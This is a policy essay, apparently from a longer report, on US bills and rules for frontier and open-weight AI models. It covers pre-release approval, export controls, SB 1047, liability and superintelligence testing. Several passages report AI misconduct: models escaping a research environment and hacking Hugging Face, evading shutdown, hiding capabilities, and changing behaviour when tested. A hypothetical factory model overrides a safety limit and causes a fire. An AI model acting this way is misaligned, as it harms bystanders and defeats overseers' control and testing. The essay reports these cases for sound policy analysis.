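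The Senate draft in the table, which comes from talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, would let a company challenge a blocking decision in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have, and had published no text. Jacobs's office also promises due process in the SAFE AI Act. Under the Senate approach, a company would sue after the government had blocked its model, while under Anthropic's the government would have to win in court before it could block one. A small laboratory would much prefer Anthropic's approach, since a lawsuit could easily outlast its model's useful life.

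### What the government already does

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan described a 30-day review in their Bloomberg Government opinion article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

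The government soon went beyond inviting developers to take part. About 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Two weeks later OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, although it had planned to open it to everyone. OpenAI said that the government had asked for a limited preview, and that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

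The hold lasted 12 days. OpenAI agreed to a request, not an order, but it had just seen a competitor come under export controls. The Center for American Progress argues that the episode formalized government approval for releasing frontier models. That seems a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public, whatever the legal position was.

Officials were also discussing open models by then. *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) quotes a press report about a meeting on 9 June, where a representative of Reflection AI asked for exemptions for open-source models based on their capabilities. Reflection is an American company that plans to publish its models but had not yet released one. Lambert has worked on the Allen Institute's open models and writes a newsletter about the field.

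*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the White House created a Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By early December the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor gives the government another source of information about a developer before it launches anything, though hiring one isn't the same as getting permission for a release. A company with a compliance department can probably find an auditor in a few weeks, but an open laboratory would find it harder, if the SI Force counts it as a frontier developer at all.

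Small developers have some reason to prefer a statute to this kind of informal practice. OpenAI's executives can talk to senior officials while they wait, but a nonprofit may not know whom to call, and there is no procedure for appealing a White House request. Lambert expects any capability limit to rise more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because closed-model companies lobby more effectively. A law with published criteria and a firm deadline would reduce that disadvantage, even if the criteria were strict.

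### Judging modifications in advance

The GPT-5.6 launch shows how a review of a closed model can work. OpenAI could watch a few partners use the model, fix problems and then give more people access. If the evaluators had missed something, the company could have added a filter or withdrawn the model after the broad launch. A publisher can't recall an open model's weights once they are released, so the evaluator has to judge both the model as submitted and everything others might turn it into.

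A developer can test how dangerous an open-weight model could become by making the harmful modifications itself before release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as harmful as they could make it, training it on biological tasks with access to a web browser and, separately, on hacking challenges. The modified versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "high" danger level in both fields, but slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI decided it could publish the weights.

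This is a much better test than asking the original model for a bomb recipe and noting that it refuses. But it covers only the modifications the evaluators thought of and could make with their data and budget. Two years later, someone else may have better training data or a stronger model to distill from. A law could require the evaluator to consider an attacker with a stated budget, say $100,000 of computing and publicly available data. Without such a limit, an evaluator could never finish, because almost any capable model becomes dangerous after enough additional training.

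Some conditions can work for open weights, though each has drawbacks. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, from a version with 124 million weights in February to the full version with 1.5 billion in November, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. By August, two researchers had built and published their own version of the full-size model, so delaying the last release did little to limit access. A developer can also offer a hosted version for a few months before publishing the weights. This shows how people misuse the unmodified model, but not what they would do after fine-tuning it.

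A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training text. In 2025, researchers at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of it, but they could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt. But an official can't easily require this filtering at the end of a review, because the developer would have to train the model again.

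Defenders of approval accept that open weights are harder to review. They reply that irreversibility is exactly why somebody should check first. A simple calculation shows the force of this. The harm that a review can be expected to prevent is roughly

p × q × h × T,

where p is the probability that the model has a serious hidden danger, q the probability that the review finds it, h the harm per month and T the number of months the harm would last. If a company could withdraw a hosted model after one month, T is 1. If criminals could use published weights for two years, T is 24. With the other numbers equal, reviewing the open model prevents 24 times as much harm.

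The other numbers aren't always equal. Evaluators are less likely to find the danger in an open-weight model, because they have to anticipate modifications. The calculation also assumes that stopping the release would prevent the harm, but most of the harm would happen anyway if people can already download an equally capable model. The defenders' argument is therefore strong for an open model that is clearly more capable than anything already available, and weak for one that is a year behind. Reflection's idea of exempting models by capability would fit this fairly well if the exemption also depended on tests of modified versions.

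### A nonprofit waiting for a decision

Suppose a nonprofit uses donated computing to train an open-source model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. It finishes training and submits the model on 1 March. The law gives the evaluator 30 days, the same period that Obernolte and Trahan set for the voluntary review.

While the nonprofit waits, other developers keep releasing models. Assume that the usefulness of its model, measured per month, halves every H months after 1 March whether or not anyone can download it. The total usefulness still to come after t months is then proportional to 2^(−t/H), so a delay of d months loses this share of the total:

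share lost = 1 − 2^(−d/H).

If usefulness halves every six months, a one-month delay loses 1 − 2^(−1/6), or about 11%.

| Delay | Usefulness halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days, as for GPT-5.6 | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| 1 month | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 months | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 6 months | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 1 year | 94% | 75% | 50% |

A single review that ends on time is tolerable in most of these cases. But the evaluator might find on day 30 that a modified version gives too much help with a dangerous laboratory technique. If the nonprofit then takes a month to retrain the model and goes through a second 30-day review, it loses three months and 29% of the value in the middle column. If the agency refuses the model and the nonprofit spends a year in court, it loses 75% of that value even if it wins.

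During the same wait, a closed-model company can keep selling its previous model, and it may be able to offer the new one to selected partners, as OpenAI did. The nonprofit has no earlier product to sell. It could run a private preview, but its donors probably paid for a model that everybody could use.

Half-lives of three to twelve months are assumptions, and they suit businesses better than scientists. A startup choosing a model for a new product wants the best one available. Researchers are often more patient. EleutherAI published a group of models called Pythia in 2023, along with the training data and 154 intermediate versions of each model. Because of that extra material, researchers were still using Pythia years later, long after other models had overtaken it. A month's delay would have done that project very little harm.

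A licensing law would also have to state whether one approval covers all 154 intermediate versions, and whether the developer needs a new one each time it corrects a fault. If everyone who fine-tuned an approved model above the threshold needed separate permission to share the result, the agency could face thousands of applications. Congress could avoid most of these problems by making one approval cover later versions and modifications up to a stated amount of additional compute. The European guidelines already use a limit of this kind to determine who counts as a model's provider.

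### Lambert's forecast

On 12 July 2026, four days after Axios reported that GPT-5.6 had been cleared, Lambert predicted that the government would turn its attention to open models. He thought it would most likely "ban or indefinitely delay any open-weights model" meaningfully above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. The first two are closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the third is an open-weight model from Zhipu AI in China.

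Lambert expected the ban within about six months. Open models follow closed ones at a fairly steady interval, so he reasoned that one would soon match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. The government's new tests would then flag it, and frightened officials would act. He also cited reports that the White House was discussing an executive order on open models, but noted that there was no official information and that the order would probably cover only Chinese models and government use. Such an order would be much narrower than the ban he predicted.

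The forecast's six months end on about 12 January 2027. As of 4 December 2026, with about five weeks left, the government had not announced a general ban on open weights. Lambert was more accurate about the direction of policy. Since July, the White House has set up the SI Force, and members of Congress have written two bills that would give the government legal power to stop releases. The published summaries of those bills do not single out open weights.

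An indefinite delay is harder to rule out than a ban. People knew about the hold on GPT-5.6 because OpenAI announced it. A smaller developer that put off publishing at an official's request might not tell anyone.

Lambert also doubted that a ban would work. He expected the first open models above his line to come from Chinese companies, which don't need American permission to publish. The government could forbid American cloud providers and businesses to run such a model, but a criminal could still download it from a server abroad. American laboratories that publish open models would have to obey an approval law in full. Lambert hoped that an American company would soon publish a comparable model, so that the debate would no longer be mainly about China.

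### When publishing weights counts as an export

Congress could also restrict the release of weights without an AI licensing law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to send sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. Posting weights on a public website makes them available in nearly every country. If Commerce treated that as an export, a laboratory would need a license before publishing them.

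The export regulations mostly exclude published material. They don't apply to unclassified technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restricting its further distribution, including by posting it on the internet. But the Commerce Department has made exceptions. It still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has controlled computer files that can direct a machine to make a firearm. It could try to write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models, although it would probably face a free-speech challenge.

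In January 2025, the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The ENFORCE Act would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to require licenses for exporting certain AI systems and for related work by Americans with foreigners. It covered systems that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks, including systems that someone could foreseeably modify to do so. Rep. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2024 with members of both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month, but it lapsed when that Congress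 ended.

The bill didn't ban open weights, and Commerce would still have had to write the rules. But its language on foreseeable modification closely fit open models, and would have created the same difficulty for officials as pre-release approval.

An export license would suit open weights even worse than an AI license would. An applicant normally has to name the recipient and explain what the recipient will do with the item. A company with a hosted model can meet this requirement by checking its customers and blocking users in certain countries. A laboratory that publishes weights can't name its recipients, so a license requirement would amount to a ban unless the Commerce Department created a special license for publication.

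The controls on Anthropic in June 2026 show that Commerce is willing to use export law against an AI developer without a new statute. The regulations let the department notify a single company that it needs a license for a particular item, which is much quicker than writing a general rule. It is doubtful that Commerce could use such a notice to stop an open laboratory from publishing model weights, because the laboratory would argue that the regulations no longer cover weights once they are public. A small laboratory might still decide not to publish, since violations can bring heavy fines and prison sentences.

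Universities face another problem because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. More than half of new computer science PhDs at American universities go to students on temporary visas. Universities normally rely on an exemption for fundamental research, which covers work the researchers intend to publish. If Commerce controlled the publication of some weights, a university might lose the exemption for them and would then have to check every student's nationality before letting them work on the model.

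## Liability and control after a model is released

Some duties in these bills matter mainly once a model is in use. The developer may have to shut it down in an emergency, watch for misuse, report accidents or pay for damage. A developer can do all of this for a model it hosts, but little of it once it has published the weights. In 2024 California's legislature spent months arguing over what the law could reasonably require of developers who publish their weights.

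### SB 1047 and the full shutdown

State Sen. Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under an early version, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down a frontier model completely before starting to train it. The developer would have had to keep that ability until it could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability, taking later modifications into account.

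A company with a hosted model could comply with a shutdown requirement by stopping its servers and any training still under way. No working copies would remain unless someone had stolen the weights. The publisher of an open-weight model could switch off its own computers and ask Hugging Face to remove the files, but it couldn't reach copies on private machines. Building a shutdown switch into the file wouldn't help, because users could run the weights with a program that ignored it.

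Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, made the best-known objection, arguing that the bill would "shackle open-source development" (Kohler, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, 2024). Li thought few people would build on a model if its original developer might have to disable it. She expected academic and public-sector research to suffer disproportionately, at a time when private companies already dominated the field.

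Li's argument assumes that the developer could disable other people's copies. With ordinary open weights it can't, so a hospital that had downloaded a model would have kept it. But the state would have required the publisher to carry out a shutdown that was impossible. A careful publisher would therefore have kept the weights private, and Li's researchers would still have gone without the model.

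Wiener accepted an amendment that limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives "controlled by the developer". A publisher then had to be able to shut down only its own training runs and copies. This removed the impossible duty and largely answered Li's objection, but the bill's strongest emergency measure no longer covered other people's copies of a dangerous open model. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who supported SB 1047, argued that open models carry a risk of irreversible harm, and that a publisher can't remove the risk by forbidding illegal use in its terms of service.

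The amendment left other duties in place. Developers still had to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack, and to guard against "unsafe post-training modifications". A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect a customer's training data and refuse the job, but a developer that publishes its model's weights has to put all its safeguards in place before release. The bill also called for reasonable steps to make the actions of a model and its derivatives traceable to them. A company that hosts its model can use its logs for this. A publisher could train the model to leave a statistical watermark in its text, but a user might remove it with further fine-tuning.

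### The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning

Another amendment added the bill's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who spent less had no duties under the bill, so graduate students, hospitals and nearly all startups were exempt.

The threshold protected people who modify models by leaving the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care over derivatives below it. These included the cheapest and most worrying ones, since removing a model's refusals can cost a few hundred dollars.

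Thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that, besides costing $10 million, fine-tuning had to reach the bill's threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations before the result stopped being a derivative. That much computing costs about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a company could have spent $30 million retraining a published model while the publisher remained its only developer under the bill.

The publisher's exposure was limited. The state attorney general could fine a developer only if its failure to take reasonable care had caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Otherwise, as thezvi explains, the state could only ask a court to order the developer to comply. If the attacker could have done the same damage without the model, the publisher had a good defense.

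Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. His veto left the dispute over derivative models unresolved. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared later bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that state legislators had shifted from liability toward transparency, partly because of the controversy.

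### Monitoring and incident reports

A developer can report an incident only if it knows about it. A company that hosts its model can scan requests for signs of an attack, link accounts that belong to the same person and save the evidence. A publisher of open weights depends mostly on what other people tell it, so it can set up an address for complaints and read public forums. It can also look through the fine-tuned versions that Hugging Face lists under the original model, but that list includes only versions whose makers posted them there and named the model they started from.

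SB 1047 defined safety incidents to include malicious use and the theft, accidental release or escape of model weights, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The final bill required developers to report incidents that affected the original model or any derivative under their control, so a publisher had no duty to investigate every fine-tuned copy.

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, posted by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify and copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Reportable incidents include unauthorized access to or modification of the weights, which makes little sense once a license has authorized everyone to do both. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring. A laboratory that publishes weights could notice this in its own experiments but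 not when the model runs on other people's computers.

The same list includes "loss of control of such model". Read literally, the phrase could describe any release of weights, since the publisher gives up control on purpose. The sponsors surely meant a model acting against the people who run it. A sentence saying so would help, as would a rule that a publisher need report only what it knows.

Congress could also require whoever runs the model to monitor its use. Many companies sell access to open models on their own servers, and they can keep the same kinds of logs as OpenAI or Anthropic. This rule would still miss private copies, including those run by hospitals that chose an open model to keep their data in-house.

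### The House kill switch bill

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran revived the shutdown duty on 23 July 2026 with their House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face on their own. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. Penalties could reach $20 million a day.

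Events that could trigger a response include a model hiding its capabilities or evading a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. A company hosting a model could respond in stages, for example by limiting requests per minute, cutting off the model's internet access, or suspending it entirely. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it as fast as their hardware allows, whatever the publisher does.

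The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A university or nonprofit laboratory would fall far below the revenue threshold. At the $2 chip-hour price, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Even Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, would probably have been exempt, because it would have cost around $53 million on the same assumptions.

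If the government could order a rich company to stop every copy of a larger model it had published, the company would owe up to $600 million after 30 days for failing to follow an order it couldn't carry out. Politico's account of the bill doesn't mention limiting such orders to models the developer controls. Lieu and Moran could borrow that limit from SB 1047. The bill would still cover the kind of incident that prompted it, because OpenAI's models were in the company's own research environment when they escaped.

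Li's worry applies much better to hosted models. A startup or university group that fine-tunes a closed model through the owner's service would lose its version if the government shut down the original, while anyone who had built on downloaded weights could carry on. Foreign governments are already uneasy about how much control Washington has over American models, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch", according to a Reuters report that Politico cites. A shutdown law could make downloadable models, including Chinese ones, more attractive to foreign universities and businesses.

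### Robinson's criticism of the SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act draft brings back liability, which the state bills had largely dropped. Its sponsors released the text on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues paraphrase the draft as making developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties". Jacob Robinson, a critic of the draft, claimed that month that this makes laboratories liable for versions of their models that others have fine-tuned.

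Whether Robinson is right depends partly on whose model the law considers a fine-tuned version to be. His reading follows almost automatically if it is still the original laboratory's, but the laboratory would normally not be liable if the person who fine-tuned the model becomes its developer.

A court would also have to decide whose intentions determine whether an action was "unintended". Suppose a criminal fine-tunes a published model and uses it to break into a bank, without the laboratory intending it. If the laboratory's intentions count, it could be liable for nearly every crime someone commits with its model. If the intentions of the person running the model count, the rule covers only accidents, such as an AI agent that hacks a supplier while trying to complete an innocent task. The second reading fits the OpenAI incident better.

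Robinson's claim is therefore plausible, especially for accidents involving a modified model, but the paraphrase doesn't establish it. The November announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs doesn't settle the question either. It describes civil penalties, which go to the government, but doesn't mention liability to injured people or fine-tuned models. In it, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking experts' comments on the text. Open laboratories have good reason to ask for a sentence on derivative models before anyone introduces the bill.

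Trahan's separate liability proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

### Who pays when a modified model causes damage

Suppose a private university publishes the weights of a model, and a small company fine-tunes the model to manage the electrical equipment in its factory. The model overrides a safety limit to finish a production run, causing a fire that destroys a neighbor's warehouse. The loss is $30 million, and the company has $4 million to cover it, including insurance.

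Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if it was careful. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has written a model state bill of this kind. People who suffer catastrophic harm from a frontier model would not have to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control" (Future of Life Institute, 2026). One warehouse fire probably isn't a catastrophe under that bill, but if strict liability did apply, the neighbor would collect $30 million from the university. The university would then sue the company, recover $4 million and be left with a loss of $26 million.

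Under negligence, the neighbor has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the reduction in the chance of an accident and L the size of the loss. Say the company could have installed a fixed electrical cutoff for $20,000, which would have lowered the chance of a fire by one percentage point. That precaution was worth 0.01 × $30 million, or $300,000, so the company was negligent.

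The university's duty is less certain. Suppose an extra $200,000 of testing would have lowered the risk at this factory by a hundredth of a percentage point. The benefit to this factory is only $3,000. But if 100 similar factories use the model, the total benefit is $300,000, and the university should have run the test. Its duty would depend on how many people it should have expected to use the model in this way, which is hard to predict for a free download.

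The university would also argue that the company's fine-tuning caused the fire. Courts are less likely to accept that defense if the modification was foreseeable, and a laboratory that publishes weights usually expects people to modify them. A disclaimer in the license might protect the university against the company, which accepted it, but not against the neighbor, who never saw it.

A third approach treats anyone who modifies a model as a developer. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), provides that anyone who fine-tunes a model "is a developer of that fine-tuned model". Unlike under SB 1047, the company would be a developer however little it spent. If the law made it the only developer and excused the university, the company would pay its $4 million and the neighbor would bear the rest of the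 loss.

Ball's draft doesn't go quite that far. Under it, a court should consider how the developer distributed the model and who had "material control" of it, meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. The university had neither inside the factory, so it would have a strong argument against liability. It would not be immune, because the draft creates no presumption for or against anyone and leaves the burden of proof unchanged.

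An earlier bill by Ball and two co-authors would have given publishers more protection. It would have presumed users responsible for misuse unless they could show that a failure of the model itself caused the harm, according to one co-author's newsletter, From the New World. With open weights, an expert could test this by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same instructions and comparing what they do. That is harder with a hosted model that the company has since replaced.

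The table shows who pays the $30 million after the university and the company settle with each other. The last two rows assume that the university was also careless and that a jury found it 10% responsible.

| Rule | University | Company | Neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the original developer | $26 million | $4 million | Nothing |
| Negligence, and the university was careful | Nothing | $4 million | $26 million |
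| The modifier is the only developer | Nothing | $4 million | $26 million |
| Negligence, and each party owes only its own share | $3 million | $4 million | $23 million |
| Negligence, with joint and several liability | $26 million | $4 million | Nothing |

Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect all the damages from any responsible party, which must then try to recover the others' shares. This is dangerous for a university whose model is used by small companies, because a university that is 10% at fault can end up paying 87% of the damages. State laws differ on when the rule applies, and many restrict it for defendants with a small share of the fault.

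The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, on product liability, would allow joint and several liability. According to the institute's summary, the bill treats the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. Under that wording, the university would probably remain the manufacturer, because fine-tuning an open model is easily foreseeable. The purpose clause in the bill's full text refers only to a third party that "has substantially altered the model". On that wording alone, the university could argue that the company had replaced it as the manufacturer.

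A federal product liability bill on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website has a separate category for deployers, people who use or operate an AI system for themselves or for others. The factory owner would be a deployer whether or not it had changed any of the model's weights. This category is useful for open models because it depends on who was running the system when the accident happened.

### Should the original publisher pay?

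The case for holding the publisher responsible starts with its knowledge of the model, since it chose the training data and ran the tests. It can also fix a fault once for everyone who later downloads the model. The Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability gives developers a strong incentive to make models safe before release. Strict liability can also affect whether a developer publishes at all, because the developer must pay even for accidents that happen despite every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, it pays nothing for those accidents, so it has no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to publish.

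Injured people also need someone who can pay. A fine-tuner may be a bankrupt startup or an anonymous account. If only the modifier is liable, a large company could leave risky modifications to small firms that can't pay damages. The institute's strict liability bill addresses a related tactic by canceling contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. That would protect small customers from large developers, but if the developer were a university, it would also stop a rich corporate user from agreeing to cover the university's liability.

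Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, makes the opposing case in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* (2025). He criticizes the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, which required developers to plan for third-party uses outside their control. Ebers argues that the law should assign responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Fine-tuners and deployers know where they will use a model, and they may add abilities or disable its safeguards. Open-source developers have little or no contact with users, so they can hardly police them.

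Liability also affects open publishers differently because they give most of the benefit away. Suppose a university gains $2 million in grants and reputation from publishing a model, other people gain $50 million from using it, and there is a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 billion, which makes the expected harm $10 million. Publication leaves society $42 million better off on average, but a university that had to pay for the accident would expect to lose $8 million, so it wouldn't publish. A company with 10 million paying customers could cover the same risk by charging each of them $1 more.

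If other people gained only $5 million from the model, the expected harm would exceed the total benefit, and liability would rightly discourage the release. Nobody can estimate these figures well for a new model, so an insurer might charge far more than $10 million or refuse to cover the university.

The least-cost principle favors the publisher in the factory example, because the company could have prevented the fire for $20,000 and the university didn't know the factory existed. But it can favor holding the publisher liable when a model helps a terrorist make a pathogen. The terrorist won't take precautions and can't compensate the victims, while the publisher could have tested for the ability or removed the relevant training data. A law that required publishers to take reasonable care before release, and held modifiers and operators responsible for what they do afterward, would suit both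 cases better than strict liability for every derivative. It would leave some victims, such as the neighbor with the $26 million loss, without full compensation unless it also required companies that run such systems to carry enough insurance.

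## Testing and reporting for early signs of superintelligence

Two of the bills would have the government look for signs that AI is approaching superintelligence or starting to improve itself with little human help. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Hawley and Blumenthal, would require testing above a compute threshold. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180), from Whitesides and Harrigan, would set conditions for tests that developers agree to take.

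### What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires

The official bill text defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
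- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

A system that is only as good as people could qualify, because the bill uses the word "match". Most definitions of superintelligence set a higher standard. The bill gives no figure for "long stretches" or "most domains". The clause on easy modification matters most for open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it or connect it to a better agent program (software that lets a model plan, use tools and work through long tasks).

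The Energy Department would use this definition to decide what to look for when it advises Congress. A developer's duties depend instead on whether its model reaches the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so even a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would subject its developer to every duty in the bill. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have none of those duties, however capable its model.

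Covered developers must join the testing program and, on request, give the department what it needs for testing. This can include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. An open-source project would already have published most of this, so it would give up less than a company with trade secrets. The bill has no rules on how the department must protect what it receives, which could be a problem for a university that trained a model on confidential medical records.

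The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet before release, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that it did. The bill forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with the duty to participate and provide materials, so a developer could get an alarming test result and still release the model.

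A developer might still have to wait, because the bill doesn't define what counts as participating. If joining the program and answering requests is enough, a laboratory could publish within days. If the tests have to be finished first, a slow department could delay a release indefinitely, since the bill sets no deadline for completing them. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill also provides no new funding, and calls it a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly become an active one.

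The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". It doesn't define "open-source", but publishing weights alone would also count as a release. Giving the weights to a partner at another university probably would too, although the ban applies only to deployment for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A university that trained a large model purely for its own experiments could argue that the law didn't apply to it at all.

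The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, whatever the developer's size, with no maximum. It applies to refusing to take part in the program and to deploying without taking part. A laboratory that had already published weights could probably end the violation by joining. If that took a month, it would owe at least $30 million, more than three times the estimated $9 million computing cost of the Apertus training run.

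The bill has no exemption for universities or nonprofits. MIRI, which supports the bill, wanted it to also require disclosure before a developer starts training or uses a model internally. The bill already covers a developer that takes "steps to initiate a training run", so the department could ask for materials early, although the developer wouldn't have to volunteer them. An automatic duty to disclose before internal use would affect a covered university group much more, because its experiments are internal use.

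### Why the Whitesides–Harrigan bill asks less of a university

The second bill, U.S. Congress' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), would amend the law that governs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. NIST would assess trends in what AI systems can do, including how well they carry out AI research on their own. The bill includes no fines, deployment ban or mandatory testing.

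The bill would also let NIST sign an agreement to test a frontier model before deployment only if the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how much AI had contributed to building the model. The disclosure could include figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much of the AI's work no human reviewed, and the method behind the estimate. The evaluation would also have to test the model's ability to do AI research by itself.

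A university that signs no agreement would have no obligations under this bill, even if it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A university that did sign might need a few days to estimate how much of its code AI agents had written and how much of that code its students had checked. *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (Rep. Harrigan's office, 2026) dates the bill's introduction to 31 August and emphasizes that participation is voluntary and that the bill creates no new mandates.

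The government would learn little about a developer that chose not to take part. Participation could become less voluntary if officials came to expect a NIST test before any large release, as the handling of GPT-5.6 suggests they might. An open laboratory that wanted the test couldn't negotiate an exemption from the disclosure terms, because NIST would have no power to waive them.

### What the tests can measure

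Both bills depend on measuring how well AI can do AI research. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) objects that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. She argues that a duty to monitor something can't bind anyone until there is a way to measure it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 partial measurements, ranging from test scores to records of how a company's researchers spend their time. It recommends using several together because none is reliable alone. The table groups some of the measurements by who could supply the evidence.

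| Evidence | What it can show | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | Whether a model can do particular parts of the work | Anyone with access to the model |
| Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Anyone who can pay skilled participants |
| Headcount and use of computing | Whether AI is replacing researchers' labor | The developer, or outsiders in rough outline |
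| Researchers' time and errors found in AI-written work | How much AI does in practice, and how well people check it | The developer |
| Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research | Whether the work needs closer supervision | The developer |

Test scores are the easiest early signs to collect, but several tests have quickly become too easy for AI systems. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. The testing organization METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest period METR could measure with its existing tasks.

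A high score can overstate what a model can do. Chan and colleagues note that some test questions come from public sources, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Results also vary with the agent program around the model, and real research has vaguer goals than a test. Tests can also understate risk, because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and change their behavior. A test for scheming may therefore miss some of it.

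In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried to test something closer to real research. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. For each question, they gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 internet access, six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

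The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and spent less than half their model budget. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Nearly all the same problems appeared in a second test on one of the questions, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program.

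The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Companies have since released stronger models, so the result describes mid-2026 better than it describes December. But a test that counted only completed engineering would have made these agents look much closer to automating research than they were. Most tests in use have this weakness. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found that only a minority check whether results are sound or reproducible.

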